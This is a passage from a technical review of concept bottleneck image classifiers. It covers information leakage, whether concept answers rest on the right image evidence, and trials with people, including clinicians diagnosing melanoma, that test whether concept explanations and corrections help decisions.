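The model with the unnamed numbers also responded well to corrections. For each species, he compared the model's five largest weights with the independent bottleneck's, and on average 4.31 of the five were for the same concepts. Two independent bottlenecks from different training runs shared 4.45. Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.01. He asks why anyone who considers the independent model interpretable should reject the other one.

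Large weights don't necessarily dominate a prediction. If all values lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a score, while five hundred unnamed numbers with weights of 0.1 can add up to 50. The overlap shows that the model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but not how much the prediction depends on them. The difference of 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed numbers often determine the predicted species.

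In another experiment, he trained an ordinary network with the added loss but no concept loss. It still became more accurate when he set 22 of its neurons to the correct answers, although before any correction those neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 80.8%. A model can therefore learn to use a person's answers without giving equally good answers of its own, so successful corrections are weak evidence that its explanations are right.

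Espinosa Zarlenga also replies to the objection that a reader can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning. He argues that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete question set, and that a partial explanation is still useful. He conflates explaining the bird's true species with explaining the model's prediction. An independent bottleneck with 22 concepts can't account for the true species, but its prediction, even when wrong, follows entirely from the 22 scores, which isn't true of the more accurate leaky model. Someone who wants the right species has reason to prefer the leaky model, while an auditor who needs to know why a classifier rejected a case may prefer the independent bottleneck.

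He accepts the concern that leaked information may include misleading shortcuts, such as the background of a photograph, but considers it common to all neural networks. Users of a concept bottleneck, however, unlike users of other networks, have been told that the concepts explain the prediction, and a shortcut in the unnamed numbers doesn't appear among those concepts.

Verghese and colleagues later proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't rule out harmful corrections. Correcting a concept while the unnamed numbers stay fixed can change how those numbers affect the predicted label, which moves the error elsewhere instead of removing it.

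### What would decide between the views

The need for leakage depends largely on whether builders can complete their question sets. Espinosa Zarlenga made the bird task incomplete by deleting 90 concepts that a builder could have asked about. With all 112, the correct answers contain everything in the photographs that helps to identify the species, according to the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues. A stronger test would use a task such as skin lesions, where the missing evidence may be hard to name. One team would get time to write and label more questions, while another would add unnamed numbers. If the new questions achieved most of the accuracy gain that the unnamed numbers did, there would be little need for leakage.

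Espinosa Zarlenga says the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable is unfalsifiable, because the people who make it rarely define interpretability. Researchers could define it as how well people can predict a model's label from its concept scores and weights, including on inputs where the model is wrong, and then test models with and without leakage. If people predicted both equally well, the objection about lost reasoning would be much weaker.

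To test whether the leaky model relies on shortcuts, researchers could train both models on X-rays from one hospital and test them on X-rays from another, where the findings mean the same but the scanners and the mix of patients differ. If the leaky model lost its advantage there while its concept answers stayed accurate, the unnamed numbers probably encoded information about the first hospital instead of the disease.

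## Checking that an answer rests on the right evidence

A classifier can answer a concept question correctly without using the part of the image the question is about. Suppose a network recognises a species by its plumage, and every training photograph of that species has the label "curved beak". The network can then correctly answer that the beak is curved even when a leaf covers it. This answer is not grounded, because it doesn't depend on the evidence a person would use.

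This matters most when the network gets the species wrong, because it then also gives the answers typical of the wrong species, and the explanation supports the mistake. Saralajew and Pastor argue that the problem also affects corrections. If the label predictor has learned to treat "curved beak" as a sign of a whole species, a person who corrects only the answer about the beak changes more than they intended. They did not test this directly.

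Birdwatchers also infer what they can't see, and Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, accept that such inferences can be accurate. They object that the answer then no longer shows whether the concept is present in this image. This problem is separate from leakage, since a plain "yes" that carries no extra information can still rest on the wrong evidence.

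### Why class-level labels reward looking up the species

With CUB's class-level labels, a network that recognises the species can get all 112 answers right from the species alone. Saralajew and Pastor compared these labels with the per-image labels, which are the crowdworkers' original answers for each photograph, and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers the crowdworkers were certain about, roughly 55% of them, raises agreement to just 84%.

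They identify three causes. The relevant part may be hidden in the photograph. The majority vote within a species removes differences between individuals, such as those between males and females. Crowdworkers also make mistakes, such as describing the tail when the photograph shows only the head.

Bottlenecks trained on class-level labels nevertheless reach about 95% concept accuracy. Saralajew and Pastor conclude that a bottleneck can score far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because some of the disagreements are crowdworkers' mistakes, which a good concept predictor would not repeat. But those mistakes can't explain how a bottleneck answers correctly about parts that are hidden in the image.

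*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for look-up by changing one attribute of a familiar species. The researchers generated 38,400 synthetic pictures covering 768 combinations of species and attribute, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. Because an image generator tends to draw an ordinary Blue Jay instead, they simultaneously generated a second bird that had the attribute and forced the two pictures to resemble each other in the early steps. People then checked samples, and the researchers dropped attributes that the pictures did not show reliably.

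Given the yellow-crowned Blue Jay, a bottleneck still reported a blue crown, and all its answers were exactly those for a Blue Jay. Bottlenecks trained on either kind of label did not reliably detect the changed attributes, and neither did several leading vision-language models. The synthetic pictures may have caused some of the failures.

### Where the species accuracy comes from

Saralajew and Pastor also measured how well the concepts alone identify a species. They trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' per-image answers to the 112 questions. The best classifier, a small neural network, was 37.5% accurate, while published concept bottleneck models exceed 70%.

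The 37.5% is a reference point that a model can exceed. Each photograph had only one annotator, and yes-or-no answers discard details that a network can legitimately use, such as the exact shade of a belly. The figure also depends on the list of questions. Yan and colleagues' classifier reached 47.4% with all 312 attributes. So an accuracy of 70% doesn't prove that a model uses the wrong evidence, but it does need an explanation.

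The prediction may bypass the displayed scores. To check this, Saralajew and Pastor trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | From concept scores | From internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Concept embeddings, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
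| Ordinary bottleneck, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Ordinary bottleneck, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

The concept embedding model's displayed scores can't reproduce its predictions. The gap is 7 points with class-level labels and 15 with per-image labels, and the vectors behind the scores contain most or all of the missing information. An ordinary bottleneck predicts from its scores alone, so its gaps of 1 to 4 points probably come from differences in how the two label predictors were trained.

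The scores can also contain information about the species. To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and Pastor built a model that computes each score from the best-matching patch of a 224-pixel-wide image, and varied the size of the patch.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
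| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting each score to a 33-pixel patch lowered species accuracy by about 29 points, so a lot of the information about the species had come from outside the patch. Part of the drop occurred because small patches can't show whole shapes or patterns, which made the answers themselves worse. Saralajew and Pastor acknowledge that replacing the network may also have changed more than the patch size.

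The paper notes that 43% is close to the 37% reference. The match is loose, since the same model trained on per-image labels reached only 25%, and the paper places both results in a band around 37% without saying how wide that band is.

Joint training restored information about the species. With 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The overall strength of a network's features can also carry species information. In a separate experiment with an ordinary bottleneck, images with strong features tended to activate many concepts at once, and removing the effect of strength cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

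### Finding the evidence behind an answer

The simplest check on a single answer is to make a saliency map and see whether the highlighted pixels lie on the right part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) did this for photographs on which the model had answered the concept question correctly. One of their methods, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes a baseline, such as random noise, into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the concept score. The highlighted pixels covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg color". This happened with both joint and independent training, so the label's influence on the concept scores can't be the only cause.

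Inspecting maps by eye doesn't give a score for the whole model. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use CUB's annotated body parts to compute one:

1. Crop each photograph to the bird, so that all birds are about the same size.
2. For each concept present in the photograph, compute a heatmap of the pixels that influenced its score.
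3. Draw a 90 × 90-pixel box around the highest point of the heatmap, and check whether the annotated body part lies inside it.
4. Average the results over the photographs for each concept, then over the concepts.

Ordinary bottlenecks scored between 11.7% and 26.2% with eight different backbones. If the images were 224 pixels wide, as is common, the box covers 16% of the picture, so the lowest scores are no better than a randomly placed box would get. Label-free models scored 12.0% to 32.3%, and post-hoc bottlenecks scored 10.7% to 46.4%.

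Both tests depend on the heatmap being right. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

### Removing the evidence

Masking avoids heatmaps by changing the image. Raman and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Record the concept score for the original image.
2. Black out the part that the concept describes, and record how much the score changes.
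3. Restore the image, black out a part that belongs to an unrelated concept, and record the change again.
4. Average both changes over many images and concepts. In a grounded model, the first is large and the second is close to zero.

They ran it on CUB, on everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and on artificial images where each position holds a square or a triangle, chosen independently.

| Average change in the concept score | Relevant part masked | Unrelated part masked |
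|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Scenes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |

In bird photographs, masking the relevant part had almost the same effect as masking an unrelated one. In one photograph, blacking out the tail did not change the answer about the tail's colour. The changes were also small, but this is weaker evidence because most concepts are absent from any given bird, and covering a part rarely makes an absent concept appear present.

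Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embeddings may improve grounding. The table gives little support for this, because the embeddings' scores also change almost equally under both masks. The ordinary bottleneck, by contrast, relied mostly on the right evidence for the artificial shapes, where one shape does not help predict another.

Other masking tests on birds gave similar results. In an example from Huang and colleagues, removing a bird's head lowered the probability of "gray forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out a box around the relevant part, and a label-free model's scores kept 87% of their value on average. When Saralajew and Pastor blurred the relevant part, the scores of a concept embedding model fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases,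 and the scores would not have shown a reader why.

Related concepts make such failures easy. Suppose a classifier already knows several other concepts. Each of them has a value that predicts the concept in question with an error of at most α, and that value occurs in at least a fraction β of images. With s such clues, Raman and colleagues show that a predictor can ignore the concept's own evidence and still have an error of at most

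α + (1 − β)^s

If the clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none is available. With ten clues, each available in 30% of images and wrong 3% of the time, the bound is 0.03 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.06. A predictor that never examines the tail could be right about its colour 94% of the time.

A network can also rely on the wrong evidence when the concepts are independent. Raman and colleagues searched for pixel changes outside a shape's position that would alter the answer about that shape. Their networks answered every question about the original images correctly, but these changes shifted the concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. The search could change the pixels by any amount, so the results don't show how likely such shifts are with real images. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on altered images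 all failed to solve the problem without lowering accuracy.

### Swapping the background

Koh and colleagues got a more favourable result with TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that tests whether a classifier relies on the background. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. During training, each species had its own randomly chosen type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds between species, so all robins might appear on grassy plains.

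| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.627 | – |
| Joint | 0.482 | 0.069 |
| Sequential | 0.496 | 0.072 |
| Independent | 0.482 | 0.072 |

On ordinary CUB, the black box had been the more accurate model. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to several species sharing each concept. A yellow belly, for example, appears against many kinds of background during training, so no single background predicts it well.

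This is compatible with the failed masking tests. Because different species share concepts, a yellow belly isn't tied to any one background, but a species' belly and head still appear together in nearly every training photograph. A network that recognises the species by its head and infers the belly colour from the species can therefore do well when the background changes and still fail when someone covers the belly.

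The bottlenecks still relied partly on the background. Their species error was at least twice as high as on ordinary CUB, and their concept error rose from about 3% to 7%. In TravelingBirds the background identifies the species during training, and the species determines all 112 answers, so a bottleneck could still look up the answers from the background. Koh and colleagues caution that whether a bottleneck is more robust depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

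### Labels for each image

Labelling the concepts in each image separately removes the reward for look-up if the labels are accurate and the concepts occur in varied combinations. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using artificial pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the class was the type of poker hand. With per-image concept labels and many combinations of cards, 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for most concepts was on the right card.

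In another version, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network had no way to learn from training which card was which. It then predicted most concepts from the wrong parts of the picture, even though its concept accuracy was 99.99%. The four of clubs was an exception, probably because it appeared in more than one type of hand.

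Real labels are rarely this clean, and an ordinary bottleneck trained on CUB's per-image labels had an average concept AUC of only 64%. In Bader and colleagues' experiments, bottlenecks trained on per-image labels were also unreliable on new combinations of attributes.

### Local features

Computing each score from a small patch guarantees that the evidence is local, but not that it comes from the right part of the image. Saralajew and Pastor located the patch that produced each correct "yes" from their 33-pixel model and checked whether it was within about 34 pixels of the annotated part.

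| Part that the concept describes | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model used the head as a proxy for the body, wings and tail. These labels give every image of a species the same answers, and the head is distinctive enough to predict them. Masking confirmed this, as blurring the relevant part lowered the score by an average of 0.755 for the head but only 0.135 for other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

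Per-image labels reduced the bias towards the head, but the tail and legs remained hard to locate, perhaps because they are small and at the edge of the bird.

### Part prototypes

Huang and colleagues blame poor grounding on average pooling, which mixes the features from all regions before the network predicts the concepts. Their model instead compares every region with 2,000 part prototypes, which are learned patterns that each represent a piece of an object, such as a type of wing. It keeps the best match for each prototype and predicts the concepts from those matches. Extra training losses keep the regions aligned with the image and encourage concepts about the same part to use the same region.

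This raised their localisation score to between 42% and 70%, with species accuracy close to that of a black-box model. The scores aren't fully comparable, because they located the evidence with the prototypes' own maps in the new model and with a saliency method in the older ones. A region in a deep network's features can also contain information from elsewhere in the image, which the extra losses discourage but don't rule out.

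Jeon and colleagues adapted the idea to label-free models. They use CLIP to compare small crops of the image with the written concepts, and the results guide one prototype per concept towards matching regions. Training then moves the evidence for each concept score to those regions. When the relevant part of a bird image was blacked out, the concept scores still kept 79% of their value, compared with 87% for the earlier label-free model. On photographs of skin disease, the figures were 66% and 81%. Jeon and colleagues say the dependence on CLIP is a limitation, because CLIP has its own biases and was not built to recognise fine details.

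### Prototype-grounded concept models

Prototypes can also show a person what the model counts as an example of each concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build a classifier that answers in three steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait.
2. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes and estimates which one it matches.
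3. The part takes its concept answers from the matching prototype, and the label predictor uses these answers.

Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real image. It recomputes the prototype's internal representation from that image part, so the representation can't contain information the image part lacks. A table then lists each prototype's image part beside the prototype's concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like the first image part or the second".

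A person can check this table, and any corrections apply to all future images. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pictures of coloured digits, some with wrong concept labels. Some of the model's prototypes were therefore wrong, such as a picture of one digit labelled as another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

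Grounding barely reduced accuracy on birds, where species accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary bottleneck. On celebrity faces, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5%. More prototypes make the model more accurate but give a person a longer table to check. A neural network still compares the pictures, and the table doesn't explain why it rates two of them as similar.

The method depends on dividing the image into useful parts, but Colamonaco and colleagues treated each CUB photograph as a single part. Every prototype is therefore a picture of a whole bird with a list of attributes. The table shows which birds the model associates with a curved beak, but a new photograph can match one of those birds because of its plumage, even when its beak is hidden.

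## Testing the explanations with people

A concept explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still not help anyone make a better decision. To find out whether it helps, a trial needs four groups of people doing the same task:

1. One group gets no help.
2. One sees only the classifier's label.
3. One sees the label and the answers to the concept questions.
4. One can also change those answers and see the new label.

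The second group, which sees only the predicted label, shows how much the prediction helps. The third shows how much the explanation adds, and the fourth shows how much being able to change answers adds. Without the second group, researchers might credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the label. They also need to know the classifier's own accuracy, because anyone who always accepts its label will be exactly as accurate as the classifier.

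### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues made this four-way comparison in two online studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each participant belonged to one group and judged ten items. The classifier used six concepts. The researchers chose the items so that it labeled eight of the ten correctly. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

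| Accuracy | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows, when the classifier was right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

Every kind of help raised accuracy on emails, but the three groups with help did not differ significantly from one another. The concepts helped mainly when the classifier was wrong. On those emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

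For sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help. Neither differed significantly from the label-only group, so this doesn't show that concepts help more than a label alone. Even the best groups did only slightly better than the 80% accuracy they would have had by always accepting the classifier's label.

The concepts also did not clearly protect people from wrong labels in the sparrow task. Judging from the overall figures, when the classifier was wrong, people without help were right about 70% of the time and people with help were right only 50% to 60% of the time, although these differences were not significant.

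### Who changed the answers

Participants were more likely to change an answer if it disagreed with the reference label. In the email study, they changed 22% of the answers that disagreed and 9% of those that agreed. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% and 5%. Changing answers made no difference to accuracy in the email study. In the sparrow study, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one answer and 79% when they changed none.

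About a third of the people who could change answers never did. Excluding them raises the editable group's accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence for editable concepts, because the people who remain may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. But it did raise the editable group's odds of a right answer on emails from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without help, so motivation could still explain part of the result.

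They conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task hard, can identify the concepts easily and actively use the editing feature. Two annotators initially agreed on 90% of the concept answers for sparrows but only 74% for emails. But the sparrow task was also less familiar, so the studies can't separate the effects of the first two conditions. Separating them would take a familiar task with clear concepts or an unfamiliar one with vague concepts.

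People's corrections can also improve a classifier's accuracy less than simulated ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model. Some players could change its concept scores with sliders. With a less accurate model, their changes improved or maintained the accuracy of its advice, but with an accurate model they made the advice worse. In about two-thirds of the changes, players chose intermediate values or moved the same slider repeatedly instead of simply correcting a concept. Many players were probably exploring how the model worked. Bogani and colleagues avoided intermediate values by only letting people switch a concept on or off.

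### Trust and confidence

Neither the email study nor the sparrow study found a significant difference in overall trust between the groups with help. People who changed answers agreed less than the label-only group with one of eight statements, that the system can outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median was 3.5 for emails, compared with 4 in the label-only group, and 4 for sparrows, compared with 5. Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result when the classifier is wrong on a fifth of the items.

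Wrong concept answers may also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, the odds that people classified the bird correctly fell by 28% with each wrong answer when they could only read the concepts, but there was no such fall when they could change them. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant on its own.

Ratings of explanations are hard to interpret. In the Blackjack study, players who had seen no explanations scored 0.74 on a questionnaire about explanation quality, the same as some groups that had seen concepts.

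### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested explanations of different lengths with 125 online workers. Each participant in the concept groups saw ten photographs of scenes and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. A program used these answers to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes. Another group received example images for each scene instead of concepts.

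| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the model's label | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which answering every concept question correctly would have led to the model's label, so the wrong predictions came from people's mistakes about the concepts. Concept explanations were hardly better than example images, which took less time.

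Participants then chose their preferred length after seeing how well explanations of each length matched the model. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. But recognition had already dropped by 11 percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts, so 32 is closer to the maximum people will accept than to the number they can use well. Reading an explanation is easier than the recognition task because the classifier supplies the answers, but checking them all takes much the same work as the task.

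### When people are unsure

Simulated corrections assume the person always knows the answer. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 crowdworkers each to answer all 28 CUB questions about two photographs. Participants could select several options and give each a probability, for example 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one.

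A label predictor that takes probabilities can use such answers directly. In the invented bird classifier from the start, a firm "no" to whether the throat is black raised the probability of the species from 0.34 to 0.72. A birdwatcher who is only 70% sure that the throat isn't black could enter 0.3 instead of 0, which would give the species a probability of 0.59.

Most of the probabilities people gave were reasonably accurate, partly because it is easy to give rare colours such as purple a probability of zero. On average, participants set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suggest that people save effort by ignoring unlikely options and rounding likely ones up to 100%. Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference answers, which were averages for each species.

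When the researchers used these answers to correct concept embedding models, some corrections fixed wrong predictions, but others made right predictions wrong. Training on uncertain labels only partly solved the problem. In simulations, too much uncertainty during training made the models worse.

Confidence ratings given in words are hard to convert into probabilities. CUB's original crowdworkers marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the accuracy of the corrected models sometimes changed greatly depending on the probability that the researchers assigned to "probably". An interface can avoid this problem by asking people for a probability, or by offering a "cannot tell" option that leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

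### Trials with clinicians

The largest trials with experts concern melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that looks for ten melanoma criteria, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and the criteria it found, which it also marked on the image. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), compared the last two stages and tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles.

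| | Participants | No help | Label only | Label and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 2024 | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Follow-up, 2025 | 76 | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

In the first study, the criteria increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but did not significantly improve accuracy over the label alone, so more trust is not evidence of better decisions. Agreement with the classifier's wrong labels rose from 63% to 68%, which could be due to chance.

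In the follow-up, the improvement of 2.8 percentage points was significant, although 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with the criteria. The system showed only the criterion it was most confident in, whereas the earlier one had shown every criterion it detected. The classifier was also more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, so the shorter explanation may not be the reason for the better result. In both studies, everyone saw the label alone before seeing the criteria, so practice may account for some of the gain.

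The eye-tracking data suggest that the dermatologists did not simply accept the classifier's label. With the criteria shown, their gaze settled on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the classifier and 16.7 when they agreed. The difference was similar without the criteria, so the explanations did not reduce the effort of resolving a disagreement.

Furby and colleagues also tested editable concepts with 12 dermatology experts, seven of whom changed at least one of the model's answers. Those seven were 78.6% accurate and the other five 78.0%. The experts agreed with the model's original label on 66% of the images where they changed an answer, and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing answers keeps people from trusting the model too much, but people probably also change answers because they already doubt the label. All 12 experts could see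 and edit the concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing or editing them helped.

Most other clinical trials are small. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest prospective study, with 46 participants at six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, interactive concepts had positive results for understanding, trust and accuracy among seven radiologists reading prostate scans. Ten radiologists in a separate prostate study rated heatmaps poorly, but the two studies differed in more than the type of explanation.

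Averages can also hide opposite effects. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the length of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate reduced their typical error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations did not significantly reduce the error further on average, but it made some participants more accurate and others less accurate.

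### Chains of questions

All these trials showed the concepts together. There seems to be no comparable trial of query-answer chains. The nearest evidence comes from product search, where the user answers the questions. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that people were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. The chains for birds are within that range, at 14.7 questions on average, but the chains for news have almost 200.

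Between 12% and 17% of people's answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If people made mistakes as often about birds, and the mistakes were independent, the upper bound on the average chain for CUB would rise from about 9 questions to between 23 and 39. Reading a finished chain is less work than answering its questions, so people may accept more questions in an explanation than in an interview.

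### What short trials leave open

The participants in the email and sparrow studies were not experts, and they chose between only two classes. With more classes, people might need more help, but the classifier would probably also need more concepts, which would take longer to check. A session of ten items without feedback can't show whether people learn when to trust the classifier, or whether they stop checking its answers after a few weeks.

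The studies also used materials that suited the concepts. Bogani and colleagues used only sparrow photographs that clearly showed all six features. They removed the senders' addresses from the emails, partly because no concept covered this strong clue to fraud. In the follow-up melanoma study, half of the lesions were melanomas, and dermatologists had no information about the patient. Most lesions in a clinic are harmless, so the system could have a different effect there on the number of missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies.

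### A minimal protocol

A builder can test a model with its intended users as follows:

1. **Assign people at random to the four groups.** Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 people per group to detect a small effect. If there are too few experts, each can work under all four conditions, with different items in each and the order varied between people.
2. **Use realistic items, and enough that the classifier gets wrong.** With 85 people per group and two such items each, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Adding more items of both kinds reduces the margin without making the classifier seem less accurate than it is.
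3. **Include wrong concept answers** alongside both right and wrong labels, to find out whether people notice them and whether they then reject good predictions.
4. **Show a short list of concepts,** about six to eight, with plain definitions and a "cannot tell" option.
5. **Choose the main measure in advance.** This should usually be the accuracy of people's final decisions, compared with the label-only group and with the classifier alone. Report accuracy separately for its right and wrong labels, along with the time taken. Trust and confidence are secondary measures.
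6. **Analyse everyone in their original group,** including people who never changed an answer. Report how many people dropped out of each group, or failed attention checks. In the sparrow study, 130 of the 196 people who failed a check were in the group without help.
7. **Repeat the test after several weeks of use,** with feedback if users would normally get it.
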